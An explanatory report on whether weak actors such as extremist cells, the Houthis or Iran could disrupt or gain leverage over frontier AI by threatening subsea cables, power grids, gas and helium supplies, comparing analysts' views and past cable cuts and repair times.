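# Weak actors and the physical supply of AI: subsea cables, power grids and energy corridors

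## What frontier AI depends on and who might interrupt it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day and the computing that trains and runs them. The models run on specialised chips in very large data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city, and cables carry the questions in and the answers out. Accidents or deliberate action can interrupt any of these supplies. Damage to subsea cables in the Baltic and the Red Sea, and then the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, made it a practical rather than academic question whether a party with no hope of winning a conventional war against a great power can still get its way by threatening the supplies of that power's AI. The answer depends on the supply and the party, and people who argue about it are often thinking of different cases.

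### One answer, followed back through its supplies

When a user in Kenya asks a question of a chatbot whose model runs in the United States, the question passes from the phone to a local network, then to a landing station (the building where a subsea cable joins the network on land), and from there along the seabed. About 95 per cent of international data traffic travels by subsea cable, according to Steptoe, a law firm. Rashid counts nearly 600 such cables worldwide in *Why the AI economy can’t rely on a single digital Suez*. (Rashid runs a company that sells a rival route over land, which is a reason for caution about the article's warnings but hardly about the count.) A user in Ohio may well get an answer from a data centre one state away, without the data crossing a subsea cable.

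The data centre, at the far end, is a building or cluster of buildings full of AI chips. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and a large site holds hundreds of thousands of them. The chips also get hot, so a site needs working cooling as well as electricity. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest.

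The electricity usually comes from the transmission grid, at a voltage far too high for computers. It is stepped down by a large power transformer, a custom-built machine that changes voltage between the grid and a large user or generator. The grid draws on power plants, and in the United States many of these burn natural gas, which supplies about 40 per cent of data centres' power there, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure cited in The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026). The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many projects, mostly American, whose developers plan to generate their own power from gas because grid connections take too long. Such sites depend less on the grid and more on their gas supply.

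The United States produces most of its own gas, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have to import theirs as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. These three get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, according to *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

Asian gas matters to a chatbot in the United States because the chips it runs on are made mostly in Asia. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet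 lithography machines that the factories need to etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan.

Each of these suppliers is a chokepoint, meaning a narrow route or scarce supplier that much of a flow must pass through and that is hard to replace quickly. Their failures would affect AI services at very different speeds. A power cut can shut down a data centre within minutes if the backup also fails, whereas existing chatbots would keep working if TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow.

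### Training and inference

Training, one of the two main kinds of work data centres do with AI models, is the long computation that produces a model. A recent frontier model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Ostrovsky estimates that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation a second, would need about 400 million years to do that many. Companies finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Training the final version of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

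Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. A single answer takes something like 100 trillion calculations. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, use substantially more.

If a training run stops for a fortnight, the next model comes out later and users notice nothing, but if inference stops, people lose a service they are using, some of them at work. The Star argues that laboratories can tolerate delays to training, and that inference is a lighter load, spread more widely and easier to manage. The point about delay seems right, but calling inference a lighter load is true of a single query and misleading about the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that inference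 took up roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, with research and training taking up the rest. The main advantage of inference in a crisis is that each query needs only a small part of one site, so an operator with spare capacity elsewhere can send it there.

Final training runs also took less than a quarter of the research computing budget at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

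### Where the compute stands

Most AI compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs and production records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. An earlier estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used a different method, put the shares at 75 per cent and 15 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, and most of them rent out computing to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

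In late November 2026 the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing hardware. Next were Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and the Abilene campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These data centre figures are Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images and permits, and the exact order at the top is unreliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from earlier the same month, ranked New Carlisle first and says that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Still, the largest sites are clearly growing. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft is building a campus in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

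Losing one such campus would be a small loss for the world but could be a very large one for a single company. Colossus 2 has about 8 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of computing power at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data. Those data covered only 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, has perhaps three or four per cent of the total. That is still more computing capacity than Anthropic was using altogether at the end of 2025. A company that lost such a campus could try to rent replacements, since Epoch AI finds a lot of AI compute that the top laboratories are not using, but it would be bidding in a tight market.

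The Gulf gets far more attention in this debate than its present share of compute justifies, partly because of its plans and partly because of its neighbours. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. The first 200 MW, about a sixth of Colossus 2, is due in 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In Saudi Arabia the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 GW, according to the Saudi daily Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز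 البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

These projects may not all be built. Even before the war, the Gulf was unlikely to host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, according to Epoch AI, because its economies, workforces and power systems are small compared with those of the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also hope to sell computing to customers abroad, which would make them depend on subsea cables, unlike a campus in Texas serving American users.

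### Who counts as a weak actor

A weak actor is a party that could not win a conventional contest with its target. The term covers lone attackers, extremist cells, armed movements, and minor or regional states. They have little else in common, so evidence about one is of little use for understanding the others.

An extremist cell is a handful of people with a cause, little money and no territory. A lone attacker has the same limits and no accomplices. Either may be able to damage something on land near where they live, once, before the police find them. They cannot close a strait and would struggle to keep up any disruption for months.

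An armed movement has fighters, weapons and usually some land. The most important example here is the Houthis, who control much of north-western Yemen, including coast near the Bab al-Mandab strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. Around 17 per cent of the world's internet traffic passes through the strait. The Houthis can attack shipping for months, which no cell could do. They also have something to lose, since according to Steptoe they collect payments for the right to land cables in Yemen.

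A minor or regional state has all of that plus an army, a treasury, diplomats and a legal claim to its own waters. Iran barely fits this category, and only when measured against the United States. Compared with its Gulf neighbours, it is a large military power. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and its missiles and drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf that March. Findings about Iran therefore do not apply to a small cell and apply only partly to the Houthis, whom Iran backs.

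Iran and its proxies are easy to conflate, but the strikes on data centres are poor evidence of what a proxy could do alone, because Iran's own armed forces carried them out with a national missile arsenal. On the eve of the war, Mona Yacoubian, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, warned that "Iran and its proxies" had hit pipelines and refineries in the past and could turn to data centres, their energy supplies and their fibre routes. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* quotes the warning with approval, and the part about data centres proved correct.

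Finland and Estonia have accused Russia of sabotaging cables in the Baltic since 2024, and Taiwan says that outside forces damaged its cables 36 times between 2019 and 2023. Russia and China are not weak actors, but these cases still show what cable damage does and how long repairs take, because a severed cable loses the same traffic whoever severed it. They do not show that a group without a navy or a merchant fleet could cause such damage.

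### Stopping AI, slowing it, and gaining leverage

A disruption is an interruption of supply, whether or not anyone makes any demands. Warnings about AI's supplies tend to conflate three things that a disruption might achieve.

An interruption might stop AI that is already running, but only if it cuts power, cooling or connection at the site itself, or makes the site too expensive to operate. Higher energy prices alone are unlikely to do this. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a year's electricity for one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, costs about $1,000 at American prices, while the chip rents for over $15,000 a year. An operator who has already bought the chips would pay several times the normal price for power before switching them off, though paying more doesn't help if the site has physically lost power. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) puts energy at half of a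 data centre's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the purchase of the chips, which accounts for most of the spending.

Slowing AI's growth is much easier than stopping models that are already running. A planned data centre has no sunk costs, and Epoch AI thinks that a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could be enough to end some projects. Chips are the tightest constraint. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the whole buildout in 2026, so there is little slack to make up for a lost month at the factories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that global AI compute has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. If that pace would otherwise have continued, a full year without new chips would leave the world with about 30 per cent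 of the compute it would have had, even if all existing models kept running.

Leverage is the ability to change what a target does by threatening, continuing or stopping a disruption. It is distinct from damage, and either can occur without the other. In May 2026 Iranian news outlets with ties to the Revolutionary Guards called for foreign companies to pay licence fees on the cables that cross the Gulf, which was a bid for leverage that did not involve cutting anything. Cable companies have delayed new construction in the Red Sea since 2024 for fear of Houthi attacks. The Houthis have therefore slowed the network's growth there, but it does not follow that any cable company or government has changed its policy to suit them.

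## Three views of how much weak actors can do

Analysts disagree about how much leverage a weak actor can get from AI's physical supplies. Many who write on security and law think the leverage is real and growing. People who track and protect subsea cables mostly think the threat is overstated. Some specialists in energy and chipmaking think both groups are focusing on the wrong goods, and that the danger lies in those that take months or years to replace, such as gas, helium and heavy electrical equipment. The groups are informal, and several of their members accept much of what their opponents argue.

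### The leverage is real

In *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that the resilience of the subsea cable system limits what America can achieve in AI. American hyperscalers spent about $371 billion on data centres and computing in 2025. Frazier quotes a Meta executive who says that without cables to connect them, those data centres are "really expensive warehouses". He sees no fallback, because only about twenty cables connect Europe to North America, and satellites are slower and carry far less data.

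He says that whether a saboteur is deterred depends on the cost of an attack, its chance of success and the harm it would do if it succeeded. The cost is the expense of finding and breaking a cable, plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. He thinks nearly all of these factors currently favour the attacker. Undersea drones are making attacks cheaper, and Iran may already have passed some to the Houthis. The American law on cable damage dates from 1888 and sets a fine of $5,000 for breaking a cable deliberately, compared with up to about $150,000 in New Zealand. Repairs took about a month on average in 2025, and a new repair ship can take five years to build.

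Because that formula multiplies its terms, raising the fine thirtyfold achieves nothing if no one ever catches the culprit. Kauffman's *Hiding in the noise* describes the steady background of accidental breaks as ideal camouflage for sabotage. Frazier therefore wants the United States to require sensors on cables that land there and to close some stretches of seabed to activities such as anchoring and trawling, though American law can do little about a ship in the Red Sea. In the longer run, he wants a "sea shot" of ten new repair ships, a hundred undersea drones and 100,000 miles of new or refitted cable.

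Frazier concedes that most breaks are accidents, and that users barely noticed when two cables broke in the Baltic because the traffic had other routes. Both points are hard to reconcile with the idea of a ceiling. His case depends on how many of the twenty Atlantic cables a weak actor could break faster than ships could repair them, and he gives no estimate.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report that barely covers cables, starts with how the American government now uses AI. Federal agencies have more than 440 uses of AI in which the model's output is the main basis for an important decision, and over half of agencies are adopting AI agents. If the data centre behind such a system goes down, the work that relies on it may stop too, which makes the data centre worth attacking. The think tank says the country needs "continuity of compute", meaning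 that data centres keep running through attacks and accidents. However, there is little spare capacity to take over from a failed data centre, since only about 1 per cent of data-centre space is available.

The think tank expects physical attacks on US data centres to come more from Americans than from foreign agents, and it cites protesters and anti-AI groups who have already used homemade explosives. This part of the case does apply to lone attackers and cells, and it shows that they can do damage, but the report describes no concession that any of them has won. It mainly recommends spare capacity, with at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI compute by 2030, compared with $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

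After Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out (Axios, *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). His company sells electricity in the United States, so it benefits him if data centres are built there instead. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, and to spread beyond the Middle East (quoted in Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

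A cheap drone that hits an expensive building gives the attacker leverage only if someone changes course because of it. Joseph Farsakh, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the most explicit about who that might be. In *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, he describes Gulf governments asking whether their alignment with Washington brought them protection or drew Iranian fire. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States. If they decide that the partnership is a liability, some of that investment will slow down or go elsewhere, and Iran will have hurt American AI without striking an American city. Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence from Washington, but he doubts that they will redirect their technology investment.

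How much a weak actor can do also depends on its endurance. Steptoe points out that Iran has lived through a long internet blackout and the closure of Hormuz. If a party can bear a shared loss for longer than its opponents, it can credibly make threats that would be empty coming from a richer one. *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in April 2026, when no one had yet damaged the cables in the strait, Iran warned that they were a weak point for the region's digital economy.

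Iran and the Houthis have stalled parts of 2Africa, one of the world's largest cable projects, through fear and without cutting the cable. The system should eventually carry traffic for three billion people. The German Marshall Fund's *Stuck in Hostile Waters* recounts that cable companies had treated the Gulf as the safe alternative to the Red Sea. But in March, months after Houthi threats had delayed 2Africa's Red Sea section, Meta suspended work on the Gulf section too.

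Much of this writing relies on a comparison between compute and oil. In CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin make the comparison and cite the 2019 drone strikes on Saudi oil plants, which the Houthis claimed and which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. But they say compute differs from oil because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, so nobody can capture it at a single place. They call its vulnerability to pressure "far more limited and conditional".

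### The threat is overstated

A subsea cable breaks somewhere about every two days, but the internet keeps working. In *Navigating Hostile Waters*, Mauldin (2026), a research director at TeleGeography, which sells telecoms data, attributes the vast majority of these roughly 200 faults a year to routine accidents, mainly with anchors and fishing gear. He notes that a fleet of repair ships is on standby. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, puts the number at 150 to 200 a year and attributes 70 to 80 per cent of them to accidental human activity. The number of faults has held steady as the network has grown, so there are now fewer faults per kilometre of cable. The committee nevertheless lists sabotage by states as a risk.

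In *Is It Sabotage?*, Mauldin's colleague Tim Stronge considers leverage rather than damage. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Russia and China really have used fishing boats and cargo ships to cut cables. If they meant to send a signal, he writes, they have arguably failed, because a few extra cuts among 200 are "just noise". The camouflage that worries Kauffman is then a problem for the saboteur too, since anyone who wants something in return for stopping has to give up at least some of it to let the target know who is responsible.

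Traffic also has spare routes, at least in rich countries. Of the world's nearly 600 cable systems, TeleGeography counts 96 that land in the United States, with 34 more planned there. Mauldin finds that none of the Gulf states he examines relies entirely on subsea cables, although their land links might not carry all the traffic if the cables failed. The cables between Europe and Asia come no closer to Hormuz than about 900 miles. Munga (2026), in *The UN’s AI Agenda Must Prioritize Undersea Cables*, calls cable cuts a mundane "AI kill switch", but acknowledges that across much of the Global North overlapping routes absorb a break and most users never notice. Outages last for days in places with few cables, such as parts of Africa, so a chatbot user in Kenya is at greater risk than one in Ohio.

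Most frontier compute is also in the United States, far from any contested strait. Large data centres can keep running through some failures. AGSI, the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, notes that Amazon's data centres have redundant power, water and network connections. But their physical security mainly guards against intruders, so they are better protected against a grid failure than against Iranian drones.

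In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran failed even in the Gulf. He thinks Iran wanted company boards to question whether the region was stable enough to invest in. He counters that the money comes largely from state funds that can wait decades, that Gulf energy is still cheap, and that data centres there are close to their customers. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast.

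Soliman adds that about 95 per cent of Iran's drones failed to hit anything. At that rate, each hit takes about 20 of Dominguez's $5,000 drones, or roughly $100,000, which weakens his comparison but doesn't overturn it. Part of Soliman's evidence is what Gulf officials told him about their own resolve, which they were unlikely to play down during a war. He concedes that the American hyperscalers are less willing to take risks and that some are waiting to see how things turn out.

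The reassuring averages are least useful where repair ships cannot work. Mauldin himself calls the inability to repair cables promptly the most acute near-term risk. Repair ships need permission to enter the waters and reasonably safe conditions to work in, and in the Red Sea they have at times waited months for both. Digital Watch's *Anticipating and Mitigating Risks Along the Global Subsea Network* reports that repairs have become considerably slower worldwide over the past 15 years, though the number of faults has stayed about the same.

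### The danger lies in goods that are slow to replace

Data can switch to another cable almost at once, if there is one, but Qatar's gas tankers can leave only through Hormuz, and a wrecked export plant takes years to rebuild. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*, by Simorre (2026) of IFRI, a French institute of international relations, traces the effects on Taiwan. On his figures, LNG supplied nearly 48 per cent of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 and Qatar supplied 34 per cent of the LNG, so about 16 per cent of the island's power depended on one exporter and one strait. Iranian strikes then cut Qatar's LNG export capacity by about 17 per cent, and QatarEnergy, the state company, said repairs could take three to five years. By comparison, the average cable repair in 2025 took 32 days, according to Frazier. Taiwan's chipmakers also buy most of their helium from Qatar and have no large-scale substitute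 for it.

Simorre does not claim that any of this has stopped a leading chip factory. Taiwan got through the spring by paying heavily for cargoes meant for other customers, and he expects that kind of resilience to weaken the longer the crisis lasts.

Advanced chip factories need unusually steady power, according to TechInsights' *Why the Strait of Hormuz is a Semiconductor Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2026), because unstable power reduces both the number of chips they make and the share that work. About a fifth of the world's LNG passes through Hormuz, and 83 per cent of that goes to Asia. Closing the strait can also reduce supplies of industrial gases, sulphur-based cleaning chemicals and the petrochemicals used in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use to print circuits. A factory with plenty of helium could still run short of something else. TechInsights sells chip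 companies a tool for comparing such exposures, which is a reason to read its warning with some care. When it published the article, more than two months into the war, it still described the crisis as "waiting to happen".

Economists who looked at the same shortage were calmer. In *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026), Oxford Economics saw no immediate threat to chip production and expected the AI investment boom to continue. ORF Middle East's *Has the Iran War Triggered Another Semiconductor Crisis?* argues that long-term contracts and earlier oversupply cushion a short shock, but that a prolonged one would probably affect even customers with contracts. Simorre holds a similar view.

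Industry figures told Simorre that in a long crisis manufacturers might serve their most valuable customers first, so shortages would show up in cars and consumer electronics. AI chips are among the most profitable that TSMC makes, so they would presumably be the last affected.

Large power transformers fit the same argument, although neither Simorre nor TechInsights discusses them. An operator that loses one can't buy a ready-made replacement. Including transformers also widens the range of weak actors who matter, since a small group that could never block the gas trade might still damage electrical equipment. A gas shortage also falls first on Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which were not fighting Iran, so any pressure it puts on Washington is indirect.

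### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about words. Anyone who uses "leverage" to mean damage will disagree with Stronge whatever the facts are. The rest depends on the answers to five questions.

- What do cables carry for AI? Frazier's ceiling exists only if a great deal of AI work crosses oceans and cannot wait. Karam, in *Murky Waters*, an article from before the 2026 war, says that training large models means moving massive datasets between data centres, often across continents. If training mostly stays on one continent, and Americans get their answers from American data centres, then a cut cable costs AI companies some foreign customers and leaves the models running.

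- How long can an attacker keep the power off? Backup supplies can cover a short outage. A long one requires either the loss of equipment that takes many months to replace or an attacker who can strike again after each repair, which is beyond most cells.

- Do shortages of fuel and helium reach chip output? Nearly everyone accepts that they raise costs. Some of the industry observers whom Simorre interviewed thought that shortages of the less profitable chips could appear if the disruption in Hormuz lasted beyond the third or fourth quarter of 2026. That is an unusually checkable prediction for this debate.

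- Does damage buy concessions? Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that by hitting civilian infrastructure Iran was advertising how many ways it has to raise the cost of a war. Soliman thinks the message landed badly. They may both be right, since a Gulf government could go on building data centres and still press Washington to end the fighting. Iran's proposed cable fees are a more direct test, because they come with a demand.

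- What does the response do to the location of compute? The American Security Project wants more data centres, with critical systems spread over sites that may be hundreds of miles apart. Soliman wants the Gulf states to avoid putting gigawatts in one cluster, and Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, takes issue with proposals to move AI work out of the region. The German Marshall Fund thinks hyperscalers may reconsider their Gulf investments if the conflict drags on, which could leave even more of the world's compute in the United States. Cables raise a similar problem. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* (2026) warns that governments that steer cables into "trusted corridors" leave traffic with fewer alternative routes, and so give saboteurs more reason to cut the ones that remain.

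## What past cable cuts did and how long repairs took

The Express Tribune's *PTA fixes submarine cable fault as internet connectivity returns to normal* (2026) reports that a fault on a subsea cable just off Pakistan took ten days to repair in November 2026. After four cables broke in the Red Sea in September 2025, repairs to three of them took five months, according to Mauldin. Splicing a cable is much the same job in both places, so most of the difference presumably comes from delays before a ship can start work, which may help a weak actor more than the cut itself.

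### How a repair works

When a cable breaks, its operators move the traffic to other routes if they have any. Engineers on land run tests to locate the break, as TeleGeography explained in testimony to Congress. SubTel Forum's *Submarine Cable Faults, Repair and Resilience* describes how the owners then choose a ship, load it with spare cable, joints and repeaters (amplifiers that keep the signal strong over long distances), obtain permits and send it to the site.

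At the site, the crew bring up the damaged section with a remotely operated vehicle, splice in a new piece, test the cable and lay it back on the seabed. Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet* calls this part relatively straightforward, although the ship often must hold its position for days. The average repair costs $1 million to $3 million, according to Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity*, a small sum for a company that builds data centres.

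Getting permits often takes longer than splicing the cable. Sheryl Ong of Global Marine, a British company with its own cable ships, told Scientific American that permission to enter a country's waters can take a month or more. Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026) reports that the average wait before a repair starts rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 days in 2024, citing an advisory body run jointly by the International Telecommunication Union and the cable industry. Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene*, which summarises a conference session, attributes the slowdown to regulation and permits and gives the longest delay on record as 947 days.

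These averages are uncertain. Frazier's figure of 32 days for a whole repair in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a wait of over 50 days just to begin one in 2024, and a few cases like the 947-day one can distort any average. Both figures still suggest that a cable is out of service for weeks, even though the repair work itself takes only days.

Repairs take longer in wartime. A repair ship has to stay still over the break, which leaves it exposed in hostile waters, and an owner who can't insure a ship is unlikely to send it. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, point out that a repair also depends on the ship's flag, who legally controls it, and whether a trained crew and the right spare parts are available. Their main example is a large zone in the Pacific where three operators share the repairs, one of them ultimately controlled by a Chinese state company.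 In a war over Taiwan, they write, Beijing "could simply decline to sail and repair". Any government can also hold up repairs in its own waters by delaying the permit.

Estimates of the size of the repair fleet vary widely. Nikolich and Gallo put it at about 22 ships. Scientific American reports that around 60 vessels lay and maintain cables, fewer than 20 of which only do repairs. *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration* (Panayamadam, 2026) lists fewer than 70 repair ships, which presumably includes ships that mostly lay new cable.

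The maintenance fleet is old. TeleGeography's *It's Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships* (2025) summarises the main industry study, Constable and Mauldin's *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (2025). According to the summary, about two-thirds of maintenance ships will have reached the end of their service life by 2040, while the total length of cable grows by 48 per cent.

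There is no obvious worldwide shortage of repair ships yet. Panayamadam gives an average of 199 repairs a year between 2013 and 2024, while the network grew by 77 per cent. With 22 ships, that is about nine repairs a year each, or one every 40 days. But the ships are not spread evenly. Constable told Scientific American that a couple of repair ships in the Pacific do just two jobs a year, while other regions are much busier.

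### What the cuts did

In five cases with reported repair times, the wait ranged from ten days to almost 18 months.

| Incident | Damage | Time to repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, 2022 | Cables to the outside world and between islands | Five weeks to reconnect the country, almost 18 months for full restoration | Nikolich and Gallo |
| Vietnam, 2023 | Five international cables | Nine months for full restoration | Nikolich and Gallo |
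| Red Sea, 2024 | Three cables | Six months | Mauldin |
| Red Sea, 2025 | Four cables | Five months for three; the fourth was still out in March 2026 | Mauldin |
| Pakistan, November 2026 | One cable | Ten days | The Express Tribune |

Tonga is the clearest case of a whole country losing its connection. A volcanic eruption set off an underwater landslide that cut the country's cable, and there was no other cable to take the traffic. Smaller cable outages happen regularly. In June 2026 a fibre cut near Saint Lucia reduced the island's internet traffic by about 60 per cent for most of a day, according to Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, a review of outages by the internet company Cloudflare. In Syria, the state telecoms operator blamed sabotage for damage to a cable to Egypt that severely disrupted service across the country, according to Telecompaper's *Syria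 blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*. All three countries have few cables and hardly any frontier compute.

Even a place with two cables can be left without a working one for weeks a year if both break often. The Matsu islands, which Taiwan governs but lie just off the Chinese coast, have two cables to Taiwan's main island. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* reports 27 cuts there between 2018 and 2022, or 2.7 per cable per year, and four more major outages between 2023 and 2025. If each repair took 32 days, which is Frazier's worldwide average and may differ from Matsu's, each cable would have been out for about 86 days a year in the first period, or 24 per cent of the time. If the breaks were independent, both cables would have been out at once for about 20 days a year. That overlap would be longer if a ship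 dragged its anchor across both.

Vietnam had more cables than Matsu but still lost five within a short time in early 2023. Nikolich and Gallo use the case to show how several faults at once can exhaust spare capacity and lengthen the queue for repair ships. Full restoration took longer than it did in the Red Sea in 2024, even though nobody was firing on ships off Vietnam, so war is not the only thing that slows repairs.

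### The Red Sea, 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 the Houthis hit a cargo ship in the Red Sea, and its crew abandoned it. The ship had dropped anchor, and it drifted for two weeks, dragging the anchor along the seabed, before it sank. According to *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults* (Stronge, 2024), the anchor cut three cables, whose faults were reported on 24 February. Rashid says that traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa slowed overnight and that cloud services and financial transactions suffered, though he gives no measurements.

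Sources give several reasons why the repairs took six months. The German Marshall Fund blames continued Houthi attacks on shipping. Rashid says that insurers withdrew cover and that naval restrictions kept repair ships away. Fortune (2024) reported at the time that permits, weather and Yemen's civil war could all delay the work. These explanations are compatible, and most trace back to the fighting. The Houthis probably weren't targeting the cables, but they made the sea so dangerous that repairing the accidental damage took six months instead of perhaps one.

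The cuts of September 2025 affected at least ten countries, including India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2025) reported that Kuwait also had disruption and that the Houthis denied involvement. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the network company Kentik, said the working assumption was that a merchant ship had dragged its anchor across all four cables (Associated Press, *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access*, via Value the Markets).

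The Red Sea cut is the case most relevant to AI companies because it slowed traffic on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft rerouted the data and warned customers of delays. ThaiCERT's *Experts Say Red Sea Undersea Internet Cable Cut Likely an "Accident"* (2025) reports that home and mobile users in the Emirates had trouble from Saturday night and that conditions had improved by Sunday. That improvement came from rerouting, long before any ship had repaired the cables. Experts quoted in the report thought service might take up to six weeks to return fully to normal, which was too optimistic if they meant the cable repairs.

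### The Baltic and Svalbard

The Baltic is shallow and busy, and about a dozen communications cables cross it. CircleID counts 11 disruptions there since 2023, including damage to pipelines and power cables. The Kyiv Independent's *NATO allies disrupt Russian exercise involving secret weapon targeting subsea cables* (2026) reports more than 20 cables damaged in the Baltic and the Arctic together between 2024 and 2026. Governments have not formally attributed many of these incidents to Russia.

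The Baltic cable cuts have had little effect on internet users. After two cables broke in November 2024, Cloudflare attributed the limited disruption to Europe's resilient connections, in a post listed in its *No hallucinations here* (2025). NATO has responded to the cuts by stepping up patrols and monitoring in the Baltic and the far north.

Reuters reported in September that a Russian military unit for deep-sea operations had used submersibles near Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, in the spring of 2026 to rehearse disabling cables without leaving a trace. Two cables connect Svalbard to the mainland and carry data from a satellite ground station that NASA uses. Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and confronted the Russian vessels, which left without finishing the exercise or damaging any cables. The account comes from Western officials, two of them anonymous, and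 what the confrontation involved remains unclear, as Ynetnews notes.

The UK government had already disclosed part of this in April, when its statement *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters* described a Russian attack submarine sent as a distraction while the deep-sea unit worked elsewhere. The statement mentioned neither Svalbard nor the United States, but it seems to concern the same operation. Both accounts involve Russian submarines and specialist ships that Britain and its allies tracked, so they provide a lot of evidence about what Russia might do in a war with NATO but almost none about what an armed movement could do.

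### The Gulf and the Red Sea in 2026

There is no sign that anyone cut a major cable in the Gulf or the Red Sea during the Iran war. Ohlsen's review of the largest internet disruptions from April to June 2026 includes damage to Amazon's data centres but no cable cut in either sea. The review is not a complete list and might omit a cut that operators quickly routed around.

Iran instead made threats, and on 9 May its military spokesman said the government would impose fees on internet cables. The tracking company Windward then said that Alcatel Submarine Networks, one of the largest cable-laying companies, had paused all its repairs in the region, and warned that new faults "could now become permanent". Alcatel had not yet replied to The National (2026) when it reported Windward's claims. Data routes between Europe and Asia go through the Red Sea, and the cables under Hormuz carry less than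 1 per cent of international bandwidth, according to TeleGeography, although Windward also called the Gulf the main remaining data link between the two continents.

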